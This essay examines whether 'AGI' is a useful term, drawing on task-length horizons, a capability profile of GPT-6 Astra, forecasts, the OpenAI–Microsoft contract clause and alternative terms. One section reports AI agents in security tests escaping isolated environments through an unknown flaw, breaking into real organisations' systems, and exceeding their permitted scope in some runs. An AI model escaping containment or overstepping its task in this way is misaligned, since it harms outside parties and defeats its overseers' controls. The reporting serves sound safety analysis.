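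A horizon of a week refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long Astra can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that Astra can do any job that takes a person a week. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a definite way to check success. The human times are closer to a capable new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project well. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard on work that depends heavily on judgement.

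The 50% is also easy to misread, because it is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. A GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent would be no help to a user whose work consisted of tasks in the second group.

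Time horizons also depend on the setup. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning before answering. The tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison with a working week is rough, but the gap is very large for what people would call the same model.

### When test agents broke into real systems

Neither time horizons nor the four-part profile covers what an agent is inclined to do. Several incidents in 2026 showed why this matters.

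On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This news led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and later a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

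According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was told during tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 an internet connection and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

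Each incident required an agent with access to outside systems, the skill to do something there that it shouldn't, and a disposition to go ahead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, which concerns access, and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

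These conditions can vary independently. Claude got access by accident in Anthropic's four cases, the testers provided it in the UK case, and OpenAI's models used their skill to get it themselves. Disposition can vary even between runs of the same model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of the 43 runs (21%). At that rate, if runs are independent, the chance of unsanctioned action in at least one of ten runs is about 90%.

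Knowing that the network was open would have been much more useful for predicting the break-ins than knowing whether these models counted as AGI, which would not have helped. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests, so even the name "Claude Mythos 5" doesn't fully describe the agent that broke in.

### One agent described twice

These distinctions let us describe Astra in two ways. In the launch article *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks Astra probably marks the start of AGI, as the company's charter defines it. A reader who knows that definition could reasonably conclude that Astra needs little supervision and would do most jobs better than the people who do them now.

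A profile of an agent's scores in different fields can show weaknesses that an overall score hides. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Astra came top overall, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

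Some evidence about Astra's disposition also comes from a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, which measures whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own product. The strength of a zero result also depends on the number of trials. Zero in 50, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

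Put together, a profile of Astra as a working agent might look like this:

| Property | What is known | What a user or overseer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can keep a very long job coherent; how often it asks permission depends on the settings | Decide which actions need approval |
| Access | Can use browsers, spreadsheets, websites and desktop programs | Give it only the logins that the job needs |
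| Length of task | About a working week, with a 50% chance of success, mostly in software | Check long jobs in stages |
| Generality | Very broad, strongest in mathematics | Compare it with other agents on the actual job |
| Consistency | All 16 tries right on 92.5% of easy mathematical and rule-following groups, but 73.9% of visual ones | Double-check what it reads from pictures |
| Disposition | No overstepping in OpenAI's own test | Keep a record of its actions and ask for outside tests |

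The office manager can use this to choose precautions. If the invoices arrive as photographs, somebody should check the amounts. Astra can prepare the payments, but a person should approve them, because a payment to the wrong account may be hard to recover. Testing Astra on last month's invoices would also be sensible, because the firm already has the right answers for them. The label "AGI" gives no reason for any of these precautions, and OpenAI's definition might lead the manager to skip them.

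An overseer would pay more attention to what an agent can access and how it tends to behave. Astra is the same model whether it is answering questions in a chat window or using a hospital administrator's login, but with the login it could cancel operations. So it makes more sense for a regulator or a safety officer to approve a particular use than to approve Astra in general.

Profiles take work to compile, don't fit in a headline, and go out of date quickly. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra already does much better on Humanity's First Exam than GPT-6 Astra did.

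### In defence of the label

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends the term by comparing progress towards AGI with a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. The area's borders only seem vague once you arrive. If you're driving from Chicago, you don't need to know whether Santa Cruz counts as part of it, because the first thousand miles are the same either way.

Toner also thinks the term worked well when AGI was far off. They differ mainly over how much its vagueness matters now. Someone who has reached the Bay Area needs a street address. The comparison with a journey also works best if the destination is compact. If some passengers used "the Bay Area" for San Francisco and others for a town a thousand miles further on, "we're nearly there" would mislead some of them. "AGI" seems closer to that case, since people use it for anything from o3 with tools to an AI that could run civilisation.

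Irving's side could answer that, with fast progress, agents might meet definitions of AGI that now seem far apart within a few years of one another. If the length of task that agents can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. This argument is good for definitions that depend on skill at computer work, but weaker for those that require a machine to be conscious or to work like a brain, because progress on longer software tasks may not bring those any closer.

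A better defence of the term is that breadth matters in itself. A profile lists an agent's properties separately, but a general agent can combine its abilities in ways that nobody listed. A spam filter that loses its network connection stops working, but when OpenAI's models were confined to a test environment, they found a previously unknown flaw, escaped and reached another company's systems. An overseer who had relied on blocking one route, or on the models lacking one skill, could have missed this. Calling an agent "general" is therefore a useful warning that it may find a way round an obstacle.

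Breadth alone does not justify the warning. ChatGPT-3.5 has the same generality rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but it could only produce text, so it had far fewer ways to get around obstacles. A generality scale can also convey the same warning by degrees, without a threshold. A threshold is a real drawback for anyone in charge of safety, because people may wait for it to be reached before acting. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, about eight months before OpenAI welcomed people to the AGI era.

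## Does the word help or harm forecasts, contracts and research goals?

A vague word does little harm in conversation, but people have also used "AGI" in forecasts, contracts and research goals. A forecast needs an event that either happens by a certain date or doesn't, and a contract needs one that both sides would recognise. A research goal can be looser, though it still has to help people choose between projects.

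### Dates for different events

Shane Legg, who proposed the term, now divides AGI into stages. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports an interview in which he defines minimal AGI as able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expected three to six years later, covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

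Demis Hassabis has something closer to full AGI in mind. In October he expected a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts more specific milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think this will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

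| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Legg | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Between October 2028 and October 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

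Legg's date for "AGI" is earlier than Hassabis's. But if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and Legg still expects the same gap between minimal and full AGI, his date for full AGI would be between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, one to five years later than Hassabis's. Legg may now expect a shorter gap than he did in the interview, but the comparison shows that a definition can reverse the order of two forecasts.

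Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. Legg and the AI Futures Project both give substantial odds of reaching a milestone before 2028, but Legg's milestone is minimal AGI, while the AI Futures Project's is AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The latter seems at least as hard as full AGI, which Legg expected to take at least three years longer than minimal AGI. The similar percentages make it easy to miss that they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

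Forecasts that give the same number of years can still refer to different dates. Kanchwala mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also predicted that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years away. Amodei made that prediction in January 2025, so his latest date is nine months before Hassabis's earliest.

Legg's dates for minimal and full AGI are three to six years apart. Because his other beliefs are the same in both forecasts, this gap gives an estimate of how much the definition matters. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast one milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and their central dates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028, a spread of less than a year and a half. Forecasters who don't work together would probably differ more. Still, if a survey doesn't define AGI, people who agree about the future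 could easily give dates several years apart.

### Tests for Legg's and Hassabis's definitions

Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test". In Kanchwala's account, developers would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the system has to derive Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity. These are different tests, because a system with the 1911 cutoff could read about special relativity.

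The test requires original work, and a model couldn't pass it by remembering a textbook, provided the developers kept later writing out of the training data. But its designers would have to decide how many attempts to allow and how to word the question, since asking for a theory in which matter curves space and time would give away the main idea. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model restricted to writing from before 1911 would have far less training data than today's models.

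The larger problem is that the test requires one exceptional achievement, deriving general relativity, while Hassabis's definition concerns the full range of human abilities. Nearly all people would fail the test, and a system that passed it might still be unable to learn an ordinary job.

Legg's proposed test fits his definition better. A system would have to pass a large set of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to the system would spend months looking for weak points. This search guards against developers preparing for a fixed set of questions. Taken literally, though, the test is stricter than the definition of minimal AGI. People have weak points too, such as optical illusions, and a system could handle most people's typical tasks while still miscounting coffee mugs in some photographs.

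If the search takes six months, a system that passes before 2028 has to exist by the middle of 2027. Legg's 65% forecast could therefore refer to two dates half a year apart, depending on whether he means the system's arrival or the end of the search.

### Milestones based on a company's choice

The AI Futures Project's milestones are easier to apply because they concern a choice. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places the Automated Coder milestone at the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The company's leaders could say fairly confidently which they would choose, without agreeing on what intelligence is.

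A company could reach this milestone and still need its engineers. Suppose its engineers could do 100 units of work a month without AI, its AI systems could do 120 without engineers, and together they do 200. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached the milestone. But losing the engineers would still cut its output by 40%, so it has good reason to keep them, and outsiders could not detect the milestone by watching for layoffs.

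Forecasters also need to connect such a milestone to something they can measure. The group's original model used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an agent can complete by how long they take humans. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

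In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. A three-year horizon takes about 1.6 more doublings to reach than a one-year horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 to 7 months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by six to eleven months. The group's model is more complicated than this, but changing the requirement could account for a large part of the shift.

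In November, Lifland and colleagues kept the same milestone and changed their forecast mainly because of new evidence, a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. Readers can tell that the evidence surprised the forecasters, but this would be much harder to tell if the forecast had been about "AGI" and the term's meaning had changed too.

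A specific name can still be ambiguous, however. Lifland and colleagues also describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. That could happen before AI outperforms top experts, because a system could replace an average accountant without being better than the best one.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the AI Futures Project's update and other reactions to METR's report. In the predictions it includes, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel predicts superintelligence by 2030, and the researcher Paul Christiano says an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. These predictions are about different events, so averaging their dates would make no sense.

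### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had to decide what "AGI" meant because, for years, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the story from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The definition in OpenAI's charter was little help because it doesn't specify how to measure "most economically valuable work".

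In December 2024 The Information reported a more concrete definition from an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Accountants can measure profits, but the ability to generate future profits is a matter of judgement. Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow system very good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion. A system that could do every desk job might earn much less if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them what they were due.

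In October 2025 the companies changed their terms so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). This prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights on its own. But the panel would still have needed a standard, and experts disagree about AGI as much as anyone does.

A good deal still depended on the panel's verdict. The revised agreement, which Microsoft (2026) announced the following April, replaced most of these conditions with dates or removed them:

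| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap, whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
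| Which cloud services can carry OpenAI's products | Microsoft's Azure had exclusive access to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | Any provider |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. In February, the companies were still saying that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Willison infers from the new wording on payments that the clause no longer applies, and Foley (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, appeared to confirm this at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Siegler, Brockman told reporters that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

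Vague terms can work well in contracts. Courts can apply "reasonable notice", for example, because judges have decided many cases about it, and the parties can guess how the next one will go. But no court had decided what counts as AGI. Under the 2025 terms, a finding of AGI would also have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights. Because the companies had opposite interests, even a fair panel would probably have left one of them feeling cheated.

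This history also affects how much weight to give Brockman's "AGI era". If he had formally declared AGI under the 2025 terms, a panel would have had to examine the evidence, but he used the word four months after the new agreement, when he could do so without starting a review.

### AGI as a research goal

Research doesn't need a trigger in the same way, so the objections there are different. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues, names six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

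1. **Illusion of Consensus.** People use the same term and wrongly assume they share a goal.
2. **Supercharging Bad Science.** Vague concepts make claims hard to refute, and make it unclear whether an experiment tests a hypothesis or just shows off a product.
3. **Presuming Value-Neutrality.** Researchers treat a choice about what matters as a purely technical one.
4. **Goal Lottery.** A goal catches on through luck or incentives, without good scientific, engineering or social reasons.
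5. **Generality Debt.** Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
6. **Normalized Exclusion.** The field gets used to leaving out people and disciplines that should have a say in its goals.

The traps seem real, though some have more to do with AGI than others. The third applies to Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give as an example. Somebody has to choose the measure's reference machine, even though the measure looks purely mathematical.

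Generality debt is perhaps the most useful idea in the list. The term is modelled on "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose agent without deciding whether it will book appointments or suggest diagnoses. The hospital still has to decide how accurate the agent must be and who checks its work, and these decisions get harder once the staff depend on it.

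Researchers would probably fall into the fourth trap even without the word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use this trap to criticise researchers who chase top scores on popular tests, but people also do this with tests of translation and image recognition. The paper claims only that AGI makes such problems worse, and it gives examples rather than comparing research that uses the term with research that doesn't. It is therefore hard to tell how much would change if everyone stopped using the term.

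They recommend setting more specific goals, pursuing a wider variety of goals and methods, and including more disciplines and communities. If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is better than AGI in one respect, because it includes a reason for doing the work. But it is at least as vague, and people who disagree about what benefits human beings could fall into the first trap just as easily.

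### Who benefits from the word

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that vagueness is useful to the people selling AI. A company that promises AGI can attract money and attention without committing itself to anything a customer could check. Siegler similarly calls "AGI" a marketing term, but sees no downside for OpenAI in using it that way.

In September, Brockman and Jensen Huang both announced that AGI had arrived. Both had commercial reasons to say so and neither gave a test, which fits this charge fairly well, though a commercial interest in a claim doesn't make it false. The term has also been useful to people who want companies to stop, because they too need a name for what they fear. But Lifland and colleagues use a more specific milestone to argue for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development. This suggests that critics of the industry can manage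 without the vague term, and perhaps that people selling AI need it more than critics do.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared general intelligence with phlogiston, the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off. Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as a reaction with oxygen, and chemists eventually concluded that phlogiston didn't exist. If general intelligence is like phlogiston, researchers trying to build it are looking for something that doesn't exist.

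This is a serious objection to treating general intelligence as a single quantity inside a mind that produces all the mind's abilities. Models that can prove difficult theorems but miscount mugs are hard to reconcile with that idea. The objection is much weaker against definitions based on what a machine can do. Wood burns even though phlogiston turned out to be the wrong explanation for it. Similarly, a machine could do the range of mental tasks that people do even if no single quantity explains how.

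### Why keep a word for it at all?

A shared ambition can guide work without a sharp definition. Hassabis has long described DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Nobody could say when the first step would be complete, but the plan attracted researchers and gave them a reason to work on learning rather than on one product. DeepMind's best-known scientific success, AlphaFold, predicts protein structures. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could fairly answer that it is a narrow system with a precise goal, so it supports their case for specificity. These points may both be right, since the broad ambition brought people together and they could then judge their success on a specific problem.

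Another reply is that listing abilities separately can hide their combined effect. Suppose a research project has ten stages that take equally long. If AI makes nine of them a hundred times faster, the whole project becomes only about nine times faster, because the last stage still takes as long as before. If AI then speeds up the last stage by the same factor, the whole project becomes a hundred times faster. Someone who tracked each ability separately would see that last improvement as no different from the other nine.

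The effect on jobs could also depend on how many kinds of work AI can do. When word processors replaced typists, many typists could move to other office work. If AI could do nearly all office work, the people it replaced would have little other office work to move to. This seems the best reason to have a word for AI that can do nearly everything, though the word doesn't have to be "AGI".

### Powerful, transformative and super

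The proposed substitutes differ in what they let people check:

| Term | What someone would check | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Performance at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, with the ability to work alone for weeks | Outside testers, if they have access to the model |
| Transformative AI | A change in society as large as the industrial revolution | Economists and historians, mostly afterwards |
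| Superintelligence | Performance well beyond people's, usually across nearly all fields | Outside testers, where people can verify the answers |
| Automated AI researcher | Whether AI research continues at full speed without people | Mainly the companies themselves |

Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI", Amodei's term, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The description is more detailed than most definitions of AGI. It includes using a computer as a remote worker does, and running millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. But the phrase "most fields" in the description is still vague.

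Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, tries to make Anthropic's prediction testable. It infers that powerful AI could fully or almost fully automate AI research, nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

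Redwood Research also worked out what AI should achieve on the way to powerful AI if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, AI should have completed most engineering tasks inside an AI company that would take a decent human engineer many months. Redwood Research expected AI to manage tasks of about a full working day by early 2027. METR's latest estimate for leading models is about a working week on its own tasks. Redwood Research's rule of thumb is to halve METR's figure for work inside a company, which gives about 20 hours. By this rough conversion, AI is far behind the proposed path to powerful AI but can handle tasks more than twice as long as Redwood Research expected. Nobody could have compared the two forecasts this way if the two sides had only argued about whether AGI was near.

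A forecast can be easy to check and still measure the wrong thing. Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Redwood Research thinks that prediction failed, but its more interesting criticism is that the share of code AI writes, though easier to count, is a poor substitute for useful output. At the time, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to their projects, yet employees reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

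In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Defining it by its effects avoids arguments about the nature of intelligence and suits people who care mainly about consequences. But the definition is a bad trigger for a safety rule, because nobody can confirm the transition until it has happened. The effects also depend on what people do with the technology. A very capable system might have no transformative effect if governments banned it, and many narrow systems might together transform a great deal.

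An automated AI researcher is narrower than an AGI, and could be very bad at nursing or law. That is acceptable for forecasting how fast AI will improve, which depends more on AI research than on any other ability. Outsiders can run partial tests, as Epoch AI did when it asked models to invent a training method. But they can't easily tell whether a company's research would carry on without its human researchers. Its own staff are better placed to judge, but they may have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

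"Superintelligence" used to have the clearest meaning of the four, at least about the level of performance. Testers can establish superhuman performance at chess by counting wins, and in mathematics by checking proofs. Superhuman performance is much harder to establish for a plan for an economy, which people might be unable to judge even after following it. Any claim about nearly all fields also needs a list of fields, as a claim about AGI does.

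In the United States, "superintelligence" has since acquired a second meaning. On 29 September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, so the term presumably covers even an agency's spam filter. Readers of a federal report that an agency has adopted Super Intelligence therefore can't infer from the term how capable the system is. A legislator who wants to restrict superintelligence in the older sense will have to define it in the bill.
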